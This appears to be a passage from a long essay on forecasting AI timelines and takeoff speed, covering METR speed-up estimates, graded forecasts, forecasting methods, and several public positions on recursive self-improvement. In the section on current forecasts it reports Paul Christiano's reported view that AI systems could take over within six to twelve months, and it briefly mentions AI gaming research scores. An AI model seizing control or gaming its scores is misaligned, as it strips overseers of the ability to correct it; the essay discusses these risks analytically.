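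Their figure for AI's own contribution comes from METR. If AI caused 80 per cent of the rise from the old pace to 1.9 times that pace, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4 per cent. They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and in half of those the superhuman researcher arrives by February 2027. But this assumes that the model was right and only its inputs were wrong. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the speed-up, the figure is below 1.45 and much less surprising.

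Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement offers only limited reassurance. Still, forecasters who publish their numbers, grade them and revise them in both directions are easier to trust than those who never say what would prove them wrong.

### Too slow on tests, too fast on jobs

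Recently, most forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The institute later scored their answers in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four tests of AI in mathematics and language, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. For a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

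The institute now runs a regular panel, which has made similar mistakes. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the panel's forecasts from late 2025 for a very hard programming test, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the length of software task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. The other rows come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), in which the writer Benjamin Todd scores his own forecasts and other people's.

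| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming test, best score in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes by early May |
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
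| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 (median AI researcher, in December 2024) | September 2026 |

The 33 per cent on the programming test is less impressive than some of the other results because, as one reader of the institute's post noted, it meant 5 problems out of 15. The last row is the most striking, since over a thousand published researchers were wrong by nearly three decades. Todd had given only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

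Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress, however. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found one large miss, a cybersecurity test on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

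Famous people's predictions have done worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, counts one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are unlikely to be the best ones. It also counts Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code in 2025 as a failure, although AI's share of the code at his own company had passed 80 per cent by the following May. Todd suggests that when the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen months.

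So forecasters have underestimated what AI can do on tests, while the boldest public claims about jobs have come true late or not at all. Neither error is much evidence for or against a fast takeoff. Someone who extended the faster trend that began in 2024 would have done well on most of these questions without expecting an intelligence explosion. The institute also found no link between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks, so we cannot judge whom to believe about the Singularity by how well they predicted test scores a year ahead.

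### How each method can mislead

Extending a trend is the hardest forecasting method to beat. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that continued the existing trend, or even one that assumed no change. But a forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend and how far. Suppose AI can reliably do tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, as in April 2026, and will automate coding once it can do tasks that take a person three working years, or 6,000 hours. That requires about twelve doublings. If each doubling takes 5.5 months, AI would reach that point in the autumn of 2031. If one working year is enough and each doubling takes four months, it would do so in the autumn of 2029.

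These are close to the changes Kokotajlo made in April, when he cut his requirement from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. His full model has other inputs, so his dates differ. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length does. A trend is also a poor guide to a Singularity in particular, because a Singularity forecast is a prediction that the trend will break.

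Comparing AI with past technologies helps forecasters avoid too much optimism. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people lived, and participants in the 2022 tournament were much too hopeful about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. But it is hard to choose the right comparison. Electricity suggests slow change, but it could not do research to improve itself, as AI might. If the right comparison is with the arrival of human beings, as some believers in the Singularity think, there is only one example, and it took many thousands of years.

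Unlike the other methods, growth models make the feedback explicit. Their weakness is that the important quantities, such as *r* and the elasticity in Quiggin's knife-edge, lie near a threshold. A model can therefore produce an exact date even when the evidence only weakly supports placing its inputs on one side of that threshold.

Expert judgement can take in evidence that no formula includes, but it is sensitive to wording. AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, the latest of which is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the 2023 round, researchers gave even odds that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers should not be 69 years apart. Metaculus uses a definition of AGI that doesn't match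 what a software explosion would need. It requires general skill with robots, which would be unnecessary, but not the ability to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas, both of which would be necessary.

AI forecasters may not help much. They now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody knows how far this skill extends to less common ones. His example is conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. "If AI research is automated, how fast will progress be?" is a conditional question.

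### Current forecasts of timing and speed

In the spring of 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does agree, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and 20 per cent by 2039. Under the institute's demanding definition, AI must outdo nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much. A company could automate its own research long before AI met that standard. The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic, and its next answers may be quite different.

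Fewer surveys cover the speed of AI progress. For a pilot study, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters what would persuade them that progress was about to become three times as fast. Neither group would have learned much from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027. They would have learned more from AI succeeding at month-long, open-ended projects. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study would have thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still have doubted it. METR has since estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which is below this threshold.

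Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was that superintelligence would arrive about one year after coding was fully automated, and Lifland's was about two years. Both forecasts leave even less time between roughly human-level and vastly superhuman AI, because coding would be automated before the rest of research. Kokotajlo's forecast is clearly a fast takeoff, and Lifland's could be. Others have become more alarmed this autumn. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause.

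### Four positions

Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of this. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says he spent a year and a half arguing that its inability to learn on the job holds it back. But he thinks AI research is one of the exceptions, because so much of it can be scored. In his view, AI that was good only at this research could make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting systems would be good at many other things.

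Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in defining a score that AI can't game. Patel replied that good scores already exist, such as pretraining loss, or how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He added that methods invented for a narrow purpose often turn out to be general, as the transformer did after its inventors built it for translation. He answered the objection that progress needs expert data by citing a study he had paid for. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did, and that the data had improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and generate it artificially. Automated researchers could presumably do the same.

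His reply about data is his best, although the study used public data sets and the leading companies keep theirs secret. His reply about scores is weaker, because loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful, and a video-game test would become less informative once companies trained their models to pass it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a program can check and on open-ended ones, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. The evidence so far fits this position well, since AI's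 test scores have soared with little effect on GDP. Their argument counts against sudden change in the whole economy, but it applies less to an AI company that is reorganising itself around its own product, because such a company has far fewer habits and rules to overcome.

The philosopher Dan Williams defends "responsible scepticism" in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). He divides the believers' view into three claims: AI will soon automate its own development, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. Each claim combines a direction with a speed. Williams doubts the speeds, partly because such dramatic things rarely happen. But he knows of no knockdown argument against any of the claims, and he thinks the best sceptical arguments don't undermine the directions.

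Noah Smith asks, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, why the debate over an explosion should get so much attention, since very capable AI would change the world with or without one. His point holds up even with diminishing returns, because an automated laboratory whose progress was slowing could still make its AI a thousand times more efficient within a decade. For most jobs and most laws, it would make little difference whether that gain took nine years or two. But speed matters a great deal to anyone who has to notice that a new model is dangerous and correct it before the next one arrives.

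### The burden of proof

Critics who argue from human labour say that believers assume what they have to show. The complaint is fair against anyone who asserts that a fast takeoff will happen, because that forecast needs evidence that machines can take over the remaining human work, that the improvement loop is strong enough and that experiments will not hold it back. The forecast that there will be no fast takeoff needs evidence too. Someone who says only "I don't know" doesn't have to prove either forecast, but can't then plan as though a fast takeoff won't happen.

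Williams repeats the old rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Suppose a sceptic gives a fast takeoff by 2030 a 1 per cent chance, then learns something ten times as likely if a takeoff is coming as if it is not. The chance rises to about 9 per cent. The sceptic still expects no takeoff and will probably be right, but homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than that. Low credence differs from dismissal because someone who started at zero would have stayed there whatever the evidence.

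Quiggin wrote in 2005 that even a small probability of explosive growth would be worth planning for. How much planning is justified depends on the probability and the cost. Requiring AI companies to report how fast their research is speeding up costs little enough to be worthwhile even if the probability is 2 per cent. The industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues want would cost far more, so its supporters need to believe either that a takeoff is much more likely than that or that its effects would be very grave.
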